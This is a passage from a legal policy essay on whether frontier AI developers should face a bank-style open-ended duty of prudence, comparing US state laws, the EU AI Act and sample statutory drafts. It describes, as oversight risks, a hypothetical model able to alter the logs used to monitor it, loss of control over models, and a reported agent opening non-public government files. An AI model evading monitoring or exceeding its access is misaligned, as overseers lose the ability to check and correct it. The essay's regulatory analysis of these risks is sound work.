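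The Congressional Research Service describes two other options. Congress could let defendants move an agency case to court, so that anyone who stayed with the agency would have accepted its judge. Or it could follow *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), in which the Supreme Court allowed an agency to hold informal hearings and announce a penalty as long as the government must prove its case to a jury before collecting the penalty.

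Jurors would owe examiners no deference. The supervisor would have to explain to up to 12 jurors why an untested model was dangerous, and the developer would have its own experts. The supervisor might lose cases that it would have won before its own judge. That is a drawback, but the risk of losing would also push the supervisor to seek penalties only where the evidence is clear.

Section 8 offers a choice of appeals courts, which has helped the disagreement over Gulf Federal last so long. An AI statute could send every petition to one appeals court. That court's first few decisions would then settle the law for the whole industry, and any mistakes in them would stand unless the Supreme Court stepped in. The statute should also say how closely the court may review the supervisor's decisions. Judges could decide legal questions afresh and accept the supervisor's factual findings if substantial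 evidence supports them. For technical predictions, they could check whether the supervisor considered the main evidence against the prediction and explained its answer. The court should not defer to an unexplained prediction about a new kind of model, even if the judges have little idea whether the prediction is right.

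## What AI laws require now, and whether an open-ended duty should be added

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models, and the European Union's AI Act covers the same models. The state laws mainly require each developer to write down how it manages these risks and then do what it wrote. None of them lets an official act simply because a developer has been careless. The AI Act comes much closer to allowing this.

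### State laws built on the developer's own framework

California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on large developers, those whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, such as how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the law sets no minimum standard, so a developer with weak methods can comply by describing them accurately and following them.

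Most of the other duties require developers to disclose information. A developer must publish a report with each new model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents within 15 days. A large developer must also summarize for the office, normally every three months, any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. Developers may not make materially misleading statements about these risks or retaliate against safety staff who report them.

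The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's conduct will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Anyone drafting a closed list of serious harms could copy much of this definition. A "foreseeable and material" risk is also easier to prove than the "likely" harm in the 2026 bank rule. A poorly guarded model with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of causing mass deaths would probably meet California's standard. California has defined the danger fairly well but has not required developers to take reasonable care to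 avoid it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the Act is closely modelled on California's law and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The main difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The office may adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed", and large developers pay its running costs. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final Act omits the outside audits and whistleblower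 protections that were in earlier drafts.

Illinois followed in July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must have a framework from 2028 and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, and its fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must check compliance and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge have enough power to do the job. This audit is the closest any of the three states comes to examining safety culture. The company must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days.

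### Europe's general duties and its code

The EU's AI Act sets general duties for companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. These companies must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can fine a company that breaks them intentionally or negligently, and it can require safeguards or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

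The Act doesn't define adequate mitigation in detail. Companies can use the code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Those that don't sign it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

In that chapter, the signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The code lists signs of one, including leaders who explain the company's safety framework to staff, freedom to challenge decisions about risk, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. Wells Fargo would have lacked most of these in 2013. A poor survey result would be weak grounds for a fine, but the commitment gives officials a reason to ask how the company responded to it.

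### The White House accord and Congress

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump described it as morally binding. If a company advertised its compliance and then ignored the accord, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might charge it with deceiving customers, depending on how definite its promise was.

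Congress does not seem to have passed a comparable law by early October 2026. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, he said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling, the Daily Herald reported. The most relevant federal bill is probably the one Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, which would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a testing programme at the Department of Energy. It would give officials test results but not a general standard of care to enforce.

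The administration has put more effort into limiting the states. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that a Trump executive order tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that his later policy framework calls for federal law to override state regulation of AI development. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the outcome depends on Congress and the courts. Each of the three states allows developers to report incidents under an equivalent federal standard, if officials approve one.

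### Carelessness that breaks no specific term

The last column of the table shows whether officials could act against an imprudent practice that nobody foresaw.

| Instrument | Main duties | Baseline | Harm covered | Enforcement and maximum penalty | Can officials act on unforeseen carelessness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models; report incidents within 15 days | The developer's own framework | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident of a listed kind | Attorney General sues; $1 million per violation | No |
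| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar, with incidents reported within 72 hours | The developer's own framework, plus any state rules | Same | Attorney General sues; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No, unless a valid rule covers it |
| Illinois SB 315, main duties from 2028 | Similar, with incidents reported within 72 hours and a yearly audit | The developer's own framework | Same | Attorney General sues; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
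| EU AI Act and code | Evaluate models; assess and mitigate risks; report incidents; secure models | The Act's general duties, with the code as one way to comply | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | Commission fines; 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Largely yes |
| White House accord | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | The companies' promises | None defined in law | None | No |

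The New York figures come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes fines "starting at" $1 million. Either way, the fines are small for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, which takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, lists four grounds for penalizing a large developer: failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and breaking its own framework. In the earlier example, a developer lets an unreleased model rewrite part of its training software with no human review. The Attorney General could sue if the developer's framework promised that a person would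 review such changes. If the framework promised only to manage the risks of internal use, the two sides would argue about what that promise meant. If it described a method without human review, the developer would not have breached it.

A developer that knows this has a good reason to write a narrow framework. It can also change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could apparently weaken a safeguard, use the weaker version at once and tell the public almost a month later. The Attorney General might argue that the published version still applied in the meantime, but the law is unclear on this point.

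The ban on misleading statements gives officials somewhat more room to act. A developer may have misled people about how it manages catastrophic risk if it tells the public it controls its internal models carefully while nobody checks what they do. But the ban doesn't apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances, and a company can avoid violating the ban by saying less.

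California's protection for whistleblowers shows the gap most clearly. Safety staff may tell the Attorney General about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company hasn't broken SB 53. The Attorney General can pass the warning to other officials, but cannot seek a penalty under SB 53 for the danger itself. The legislature said in its findings that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care", but nothing in the operative sections requires due care. Findings can help a court interpret an unclear provision, but they do not create a duty.

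Other laws fill part of the gap. SB 53 leaves existing duties in place, so victims can still sue for negligence after an accident. California's Attorney General can sue over "unfair" business practices under an older statute, and the FTC has a similar federal power. These laws are open-ended, but the officials who enforce them have no routine access to a developer's internal work. The FTC also has to show injury to consumers, a group that does not obviously include a stranger harmed by a stolen model.

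New York's office could do more. Jones Walker, a law firm, expects it to examine AI developers as intensively as the department examines financial firms for cybersecurity, with detailed document requests and settlements that change how companies operate. The firm was partly describing the Act before its amendment, so this may overstate the office's powers. The department can already order a state-chartered bank to stop unsafe practices, but nothing in the accounts of the amended RAISE Act extends that power to AI developers. The office could try to create an equivalent by rule, but a developer would argue that the Act allows rules only to implement its provisions, none of which requires prudence. New York's highest court accepted a similar argument in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), when it struck down smoking restrictions because a health agency had made policy that belonged to the legislature.

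In Illinois, an auditor might notice the unreviewed training software and criticise the company's controls. The company would have to publish the criticism, subject to redactions, and investors and journalists could use it. The Attorney General could seek a penalty against the company for failing to hire an auditor, but not for receiving a critical report.

Under the EU Act, the Commission could argue that the developer had failed to assess and mitigate a systemic risk, whether or not the code mentions a model that rewrites training software. It would still have to show that the risk was systemic and that the Act covered the unreleased model. The Commission has had enforcement powers for only about two months, so nobody knows how strictly it will interpret the general duties or how far the EU's courts will support it.

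### Two duties of care that legislators dropped

American legislators have considered open-ended duties. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain events that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Developers would also have had to submit safety plans, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). The Attorney General could have sought damages if a developer's failure to take reasonable care caused a critical harm.

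This duty was closer to negligence law than to bank supervision. It would have mattered most after a disaster, and a court would have decided what care was reasonable. Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them, so his veto is weak evidence against a duty of care in general. Still, the same senator's next bill, SB 53, became law without one. An analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that narrowed SB 53 further, including one that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

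New York took a similar course. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul objected in her signing memorandum that the Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amended version follows California's framework model instead. Her objection has some merit, because the phrase "unreasonable risk" gives a developer little guidance by itself. But legislators could have addressed it by keeping the ban and letting the new office publish guidance, as the bank agencies do for their standard.

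### The case for giving officials discretion

Wills and a later essay that builds on his work would go further than any of these laws. They argue that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules and that outsiders cannot see most of what matters.

SB 1047 supports the first point. Its main threshold was based on the computing power used in training. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it has more computing time to work on a question. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many leading models at coding. The three state laws still use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, though they now count computing used to modify a model after its first training run.

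The essay adds that companies can prepare for a predictable test without becoming safer, and that the most serious risks may come from models used inside the company before release. A supervisor who can ask any question at any time is harder to prepare for. Continuous supervision is expensive, but few AI companies would need it. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Staffing six AI developers at the same level would take 90 to 120 people.

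Wills also argues that discretion lets officials intervene less. Many of the worst risks are speculative, so supervisors could watch developers closely and hold off on rigid rules unless evidence of danger appeared. Companies would have a reason to cooperate, because officials could go easier on those that were open with them.

These arguments best support giving officials access to information and a choice of responses, but they don't automatically justify an open-ended standard of wrongdoing. A legislature could let supervisors attend any meeting and read any document, and still allow penalties only for breaking written rules. Supervisors would then advise companies, and most companies would probably take the advice. The open-ended duty matters when a company refuses the advice and no rule covers its conduct. Without the duty, an official would have to publish a rule before acting, which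 could take longer than the company needs to finish training its model.

### Regulating the company, a private regulator, and rules that come later

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large AI companies rather than particular models. A company would fall under it if, for example, its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. They doubt that officials can measure training compute reliably, because it is unclear whether to count failed runs or the computing used to generate training data. It is also unclear whether the law should cover a model trained below the compute threshold if its developer used a more efficient design discovered by a regulated model. States could answer these questions differently, and companies could arrange their work to stay just below the threshold.

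The state laws have adopted only part of this idea. They classify a developer as large based on its revenue, but only if it has trained a model above the threshold. A rich laboratory with no products to sell would be exempt from the framework duty, whereas a spending test would cover it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also want regulation to address a company's procedures and activities as a whole, including how it guards secret methods and watches for sabotage by its own staff. Either an open-ended duty or a list of specific duties could cover these, and they take no position on which to choose. Their proposal does remove a practical obstacle to the bank model, which also regulates the institution rather than each loan.

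A second proposal is a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for US brokerage firms, examines the firms and fines them. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and can review its sanctions. An AI version could come closer to matching industry salaries than a government agency could, so it might attract better examiners.

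FINRA relies on an open-ended duty too. Its Rule 2010 requires members to observe "high standards of commercial honor and just and equitable principles of trade", and FINRA uses it against misconduct that no specific rule covers. A FINRA for AI would therefore change who judges whether developers are prudent, but it would not settle whether anyone should have that power. It would also have only half a dozen members, compared with FINRA's more than 3,000, so one or two large developers could dominate its budget and rules. Courts are wary of private regulators as well. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit blocked FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

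*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, recommends a third approach, in which policymakers begin with broad principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and quickly build expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific as regulators learn. Broad principles are harder to enforce and give companies less certainty, but specific rules can go out of date and encourage box-ticking, especially when the regulator doesn't yet know which precautions work.

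Bank capital rules developed roughly this way. The OCC first used the open-ended standard against banks with too little capital, and in early 1983 the Fifth Circuit found in the Bellaire case that the OCC had not supported its figures with enough evidence. Later that year Congress let the agencies set capital levels directly, and they adopted numerical minimums in 1985. But an open-ended duty can delay rules, because officials who can enforce the duty need specific rules less urgently. OSHA used its general duty clause against dangerous heat at work for decades before it proposed a specific heat standard in 2024. A legislature that chose this approach could require the supervisor to review its cases every two or three years and either turn recurring findings into rules or explain why not.

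### Objections to discretion and the evidence for them

Wills lists most of the objections to his own proposal. Officials may decide arbitrarily, companies may not know how to comply, supervisors may defer to the firms they watch, and the scope of supervision may grow. He thinks careful design can manage these problems, and bank supervision gives some evidence on whether it can.

#### Arbitrary decisions

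*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, studies arbitrariness in bank ratings. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so their ratings of the same banks can be compared. Both groups used the same scale, but federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. A bank's rating therefore depended partly on which examiners were in charge.

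The finding supports the critics, but it doesn't show that examiners' judgements were worthless. Banks failed more often where state examiners were more lenient, which suggests that the tougher examiners were noticing real problems. A single AI supervisor would avoid rivalry between agencies, but its teams at different companies could still come to apply different standards. It could have a second team review a sample of findings without knowing which company they concerned, though with so few developers the reviewers might guess.

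Another objection to an open-ended duty is that companies may not know how to comply with it, and a federal appeals court considered this objection in a data security case. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC charged the company with unfairly careless security, although no specific rule told hotels how to protect their networks. The Third Circuit let the case proceed in 2015, holding that Wyndham had fair notice, partly because it had already been hacked and the FTC had published guidance.

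Three years later the Eleventh Circuit threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patients' data. The court assumed that careless security could be unfair, but found the order, which required a "reasonable" security programme, too vague to enforce. The two cases suggest that a broad duty can survive if the orders made under it are precise. But both cases concerned stolen personal data, and security experts already agreed on many basic precautions.

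#### Capture

The essay distinguishes capture by money, such as when an examiner hopes for a well-paid job at a supervised company, from capture by culture, such as when examiners who spend every day with a company's staff come to share their views. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred too much to banks and did not follow up forcefully on the problems they found. Supervisors' slow action at Silicon Valley Bank fits this pattern. Bowman attributes it to a confusing chain of command, though both explanations could be true.

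The evidence that money influences examiners is weaker. Agarwal and his co-authors found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. Job prospects may matter more in AI, because the pay gap between a developer and a government office is much larger than the gap between a small bank and its state examiner.

Critics are right that an open-ended duty makes deference to companies easier to hide. If a rule requires testing before release, outsiders can ask why officials ignored an untested release. If the duty is to be prudent, officials can say they judged the company prudent, and nobody outside can check. Removing the duty would not end deference, because officials can also defer by failing to write or enforce specific rules. Published audits like those in Illinois would help more, since journalists and legislators could compare the auditor's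 criticisms with the supervisor's response. Examiners could also rotate between companies every few years, though they would know each one less well.

#### Expanding scope

The critics' strongest evidence for this objection is that the OCC and FDIC narrowed their own examiners' discretion in 2026 because they thought its use had strayed too far from financial risk. Flagstar, a bank, complained of the same regulatory drift. A new AI office would lack the experience and court oversight that these agencies had.

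But the agencies kept the open-ended standard. They narrowed the harms that count and raised the required probability of harm, but still left examiners to judge what is prudent. Supporters of an open-ended duty for AI developers can fairly say that even regulators determined to limit discretion thought they needed some.

Later leaders could try to reverse the change, so the bank example supports putting the limits in the statute, where a new agency head cannot remove them. California's definition of catastrophic risk would already exclude most disputes about offensive opinions, jobs and ordinary consumer complaints.

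#### Power taken from the legislature

The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, written before the amendments, raises a constitutional concern as well as a practical one. An official who decides what prudence means is making some of the law. The amended Act doesn't fully resolve this concern, because its office can still write rules "as needed". An open-ended duty would also let officials develop the law through settlements.

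Legislatures accept open-ended duties when they ban negligence or unfair trade, but courts usually decide those cases. If a supervisor decides them instead, the legislature should keep more control, for example by requiring a yearly report on every finding and making the duty expire after five or six years unless legislators renew it. But a developer might wait for the duty to expire or spend heavily to prevent its renewal.

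#### Nobody yet knows what prudence requires

Supporters and critics of an open-ended duty agree that experts have no settled way of measuring whether a model is safe. The essay argues that this favours flexible supervision, because officials cannot write good rules about something they don't understand. A critic can answer that officials who cannot write a good rule probably cannot recognise a breach either, and that calling their guesses "prudence" only makes the guesses harder to challenge.

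Each side is right about different precautions. Officials don't need a theory of machine intentions to see that 200 employees should not share one password to a dangerous model, or that a person should check changes to important software. When they act on such failures, they apply ordinary knowledge to a new setting, as the OCC's payments expert did with unsigned checks. But an official who orders a developer to use one experimental method of detecting deception over another is taking a side in a scientific dispute. The evidence for an open-ended duty is good for the first kind of precaution and poor for the second, where officials should have to write a rule, with public comment, before they can penalise anyone.

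## Drafting the duty and testing it on a case

The three short texts below are illustrations, not model legislation, and they leave out procedural clauses that a statute would need, such as the supervisor's power to make rules and the choice of court. The drafter of each has to settle five points: which companies the duty covers, where the standard of prudence comes from, whose harm counts, how probable the harm must be, and how much warning the company gets.

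### The 2026 rule with "developer" for "institution"

> *The copied rule (illustration).* An unsafe or unsound practice is any act, failure to act or course of conduct by a developer, alone or with others, that is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation and that has materially harmed the developer's financial condition or is likely to do so if continued.

The text follows the bank rule closely. It replaces one noun, and it drops the clause on the Deposit Insurance Fund because no such fund exists for AI.

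The duty needs a definition of "developer", because the word alone would include a student training a small model on a laptop. The bank rule in the Federal Register defines "institution" as a list of banks, savings associations and branches that the two agencies already supervise, so its coverage is clear. The easiest way to define "developer" is to borrow the computing and revenue thresholds from the state laws, although they would miss a well-funded laboratory that has no products to sell.

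The wording also determines the other choices. The baseline is accepted practice, which few people outside the companies can observe. The harm is the developer's own loss, which must be likely. The company gets no warning beyond what it can learn from its industry.

A drafter who copies only the definition gets the hardest test to meet in the scheme and also loses the milder tools around it, including the lower threshold for matters requiring attention (MRAs), informal observations, and demands adjusted to each bank's risk. Copying the adjustment clause too would not help much, because it depends on capital structure, asset size and other factors related to financial risk. A developer with a dangerous model and sound finances would look like a low-risk company.

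### Horne's wording with the public in place of the bank

> *Illustration (Horne draft).* An unsafe practice is any action or lack of action by a developer that departs from generally accepted standards of prudence in building, using or releasing AI models and that, if continued, could result in abnormal risk, loss or damage to the public.

The state threshold can define "developer" here too, and it matters more because a duty this wide would be a heavy burden on a small company. "Building, using or releasing" replaces "operation" so that nobody can argue internal use falls outside the duty. The baseline is still accepted practice, and the company still gets no specific warning.

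The main change is that the draft covers harm to the public, whereas Horne named the bank, its shareholders and the agencies running the insurance funds. They all lose money, so an examiner can add up their losses. The public can lose lives, jobs, privacy or peace of mind, and the draft gives no way to compare these losses or exclude any of them.

The probability test is also very easy to meet. In the Adams case, the OCC interpreted the D.C. Circuit's requirement of foreseeable risk as "increased risk of some kind". If a court read "abnormal risk" the same way, it would find such risk whenever a developer skipped a safety check, because safety checks exist to reduce risk. The harm element would then add nothing to the imprudence element.

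### A notified standard and a list of catastrophes

> *Illustration: the notified-standard draft.*
>
> 1. A covered developer must not depart from a notified standard if the departure, alone or together with other departures, materially raises the probability of a listed catastrophe.
> 2. A covered developer is a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and computing.
> 3. A standard becomes notified 30 days after the supervisor publishes it or sends it to the developer. A safeguard in the developer's own safety policy is also a notified standard, until 60 days after the developer tells the supervisor in writing that it will drop the safeguard.
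> 4. A listed catastrophe is (a) an incident in which a developer's model, or someone who steals or misuses it, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, or (b) a developer's lasting loss of the ability to monitor, restrict or shut down one of its models.
> 5. Whether an increase is material depends on its size and on the gravity of the catastrophe. The supervisor need not prove how probable the catastrophe was before the departure.

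The spending test follows Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, and officials can apply it by checking a company's accounts. The $1 billion figure is only a placeholder. The test might also cover a carmaker that spends heavily on self-driving software, and a legislature would have to decide whether it wants that.

One of the baseline's two sources is the supervisor's published standards, which can be general, like the OCC's 2004 bulletin on new products. One might read: "Before putting a model to a new internal use, a developer must have a qualified person outside the project review the risks and approve it in writing, and must investigate safety warnings from staff within 30 days." This standard would cover many practices that nobody had thought of when the supervisor wrote it.

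The developer's own safeguards are a more doubtful source. Curry treated T Bank's documents only as evidence of what Adams knew, whereas the draft makes a company's promise binding for a time, which could tempt companies to promise less. To limit that temptation, the draft counts a broken promise only if breaking it materially raises the probability of a catastrophe, and it lets a company drop a safeguard that turns out to be useless. The 60 days are meant to stop a company from deleting a rule just before breaking it.

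The list uses the numbers from California's definition of catastrophic risk and adds loss of control as a separate item, so that officials can act before anyone dies. The word "lasting" keeps a single unintended action from counting as a loss of control, since models often do things their developers did not intend.

The developer gets at least 30 days' notice of every standard, and it wrote some of them itself. But it would go unpunished for the first careless act of its kind if no notified standard covered that act. The quality of the general standards is therefore crucial, because a supervisor that published none would be enforcing only the developers' own policies.

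### Seven deployments without a sign-off

Suppose a developer covered by all three drafts has filed a safety policy with the supervisor that requires an independent reviewer to approve each new model before staff use it internally. In one year the company deploys 20 new models internally, 7 of them without approval. Two engineers warn in writing that one of the seven can alter the logs that staff use to check its actions, and nobody answers them for 60 days. No one is harmed, and the company's revenue rises.

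The supervisor could model its charges on the OCC's charges against Adams, which mostly listed things he had failed to ensure. It could allege that the company started seven deployments without the required review, had no control that would have blocked them, did not investigate two warnings, and kept the model in use after receiving them. The charges would not mention culture, though the engineers' experience would be useful evidence.

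The table also applies the 2026 rule to a national bank with the same record in its use of its own AI models.

| Element | 2026 rule, applied to a bank | Copied rule | Horne draft | Notified-standard draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imprudence | Probably proved, using guidance on new products | Arguable, because little guidance exists | Arguable, with the company's policy as evidence | Proved by seven dated departures from a filed safeguard |
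| Harm that counts | None shown, since revenue rose | None shown | Proved, if a risk to the public is enough | A step towards loss of control, for the model that can alter its logs |
| Probability | Not likely; probably too remote for an MRA too | Not likely | Proved, since harm is possible | Open; depends on what a proper review would have caught |
| Notice | Good, from published guidance | Weak | Weak, apart from the company's own policy | Good |
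| Outcome | An observation, perhaps a lower management rating | No case | Breach | Breach for one deployment, possibly for others |
| Evidence needed | A projection of losses from a faulty model | The same | Experts on what prudent developers do | Review records, the model's access rights, the two warnings |
| Likeliest ground of reversal | No likely financial harm | The same | A court limits "the public", as in *Gulf Federal* | Too little proof that the missing review mattered |

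The bank and the developer under the copied rule escape for the same reason, but the bank's examiner can at least put concerns in writing. Under the copied rule alone, the developer's supervisor has a full file but no way to act on it.

Under the Horne draft, the supervisor would win easily at the hearing but have a harder time on appeal. The company's own policy makes it difficult to claim surprise, so its better argument is that the duty has no limit and officials could use it against anything. Judges could accept that argument without deciding that the company was careful. The Fifth Circuit took much the same approach in siding with Gulf Federal, when it worried about where the Board's theory would lead.

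The result under the notified-standard draft depends on whether the missing reviews made a difference, and the best evidence of that is in the company's own files. Suppose that reviewers demanded a safety change in four of the thirteen deployments that did go through review. If the seven unreviewed deployments were similar, about two needed a change (7 × 4/13 ≈ 2.2), and the chance that at least one did is 1 − (9/13)⁷, or roughly 92 per cent.

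The company would dispute that condition, saying that its teams skipped the review only for trivial deployments. The supervisor would answer that people in a hurry skip the review most likely to delay them. It could settle much of this dispute by having an independent expert carry out the skipped reviews of the seven deployments. Even if the expert found missed safety changes, officials would still have to show how each defect could lead to one of the listed catastrophes, and the engineers described such a path for only one model.

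The problem is worse if the reviewers approved all thirteen deployments without asking a question. The company could then argue that skipping the review changed nothing, because its reviewers would have approved the other seven as well. The developer with the most careless reviewers would have the best defence. To prevent this, the supervisor's standard should require a review by a qualified person, as the sample above does, and the supervisor should use that review as the comparison, not whatever the company's reviewers would have done.

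The company could also point to other safeguards. The Federal Register tells bank examiners to consider compensating controls when judging a computer security weakness, and an AI supervisor should do the same. The model's ability to alter one set of logs would matter much less if a separate system, which the model could not reach, also recorded its actions. The company should have to show that this system existed at the time and that somebody read the records.

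The unanswered warnings prove that the company knew about the problem from a certain date. Failing to answer them is itself a breach only if a notified standard requires an answer. The sample standard sets a limit of 30 days, so the company was a month late. Without a limit, the supervisor would have to argue that 60 days of silence made a catastrophe materially more probable, which is true only if somebody would otherwise have fixed the model sooner.

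The bank agencies refused to exempt isolated or technical incidents from their rule but said they could choose not to act on them. The notified-standard draft relies less on officials' discretion. A missed signature on a harmless deployment doesn't materially raise the probability of harm, so it wouldn't be a violation.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the company deletes the sign-off rule from its policy before the deployments. The result under the copied rule and the bank rule does not change, because both failed on the harm requirement, not the prudence requirement.

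The deletion weakens a case under the Horne draft more. The supervisor loses its best evidence of what the company thought prudent and has to find an accepted standard elsewhere. The deletion helps the supervisor a little by showing that the company once saw a need for the rule. But companies also drop rules for good reasons, and a sensible memorandum explaining the change would help the company a lot. If no other developer has a written sign-off rule, the case might depend on an expert from another industry.

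Under the notified-standard draft, a company that deletes the rule without telling the supervisor is still bound by it. If the company gives notice on 1 March, it is bound until 30 April. To avoid a gap, the supervisor would have to publish or send its own version by 31 March, because a standard takes 30 days to become notified. That is little time for an office that may have to consult the public, so the supervisor should have a general standard on independent review in place from the start. If it has no such standard and misses the 31 March deadline, the duty stops covering sign-off on 1 May.

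A developer that deletes the rule only after the seven deployments gains nothing.

If the rule is back in place but the company's rivals also skip their sign-offs, the company has two defenses under the Horne draft. It can argue that independent review is no longer a "generally accepted" standard, though the supervisor can answer that a whole industry may be careless, as Judge Hand held in the tugboat case. It can also argue that its risk is not "abnormal" if everyone else is running the same one. Hand's argument does not address this second defense, so a drafter who wanted to keep Horne's wording would have to define "abnormal" by comparison with a careful developer rather than a typical one.

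The company might not be able to prove what its rivals do, because their deployment records are confidential. The supervisor has seen those records, but it would have to either disclose other companies' secrets or ask a judge to take its word about the industry.

The bank agencies kept the right to call a widespread practice imprudent, so the first element would still hold for a bank. But they reserved that right in their explanation of the rule, not in its text. If a drafter copied only the text, a judge would have to decide whether the same right existed for AI.

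The notified-standard draft works best here because the comparison is between following the standard and ignoring it. What rivals do has no legal effect, but it matters in practice. If every developer is skipping the review, the supervisor should either act against all of them or ask whether the standard is workable. A court would be suspicious of an official who picked one company out of six.

The rivals' safe record would be a weak defence, because at the yearly risk assumed earlier, six careless developers would probably go ten years without a disaster.

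Neither change affects the result under the drafts that depend on the developer's finances, but a loss of revenue can. Suppose a newspaper prints the engineers' warnings, customers cancel, and revenue falls by a third. The copied rule now covers the seven deployments because they have materially harmed the company's finances, although the model is no more dangerous than before. The company would have avoided a finding by keeping the warnings secret, and no legislature would want to give developers that incentive.

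### OpenAI's delay in telling Australia

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's handling of the incident is a useful test case for the duty because much of the timeline is public.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the incident to 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally by 12 August, after reviewing past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the problem on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after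 the email.

Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts from 18 June, the US date. About 55 of those days passed before 12 August, and a supervisor would ask why OpenAI's monitoring had not found the incident in that time. It would also ask why people who knew about the incident didn't tell the website's owner during the remaining 29 days. That second delay was longer if the security team knew before 12 August.

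OpenAI attributed the delay after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, saying that the response "was not good enough" and that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). He said staff had thought of it as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

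These facts establish the conduct, an omission with a start date and an end date, which the company admits. They do not show who decided to wait, whether anyone at OpenAI argued for telling Australia sooner, or whether a manager overruled them. Without that information, officials could charge OpenAI with notifying Australia slowly but could say very little about its safety culture. An official with access to internal messages could probably answer all three questions in a week.

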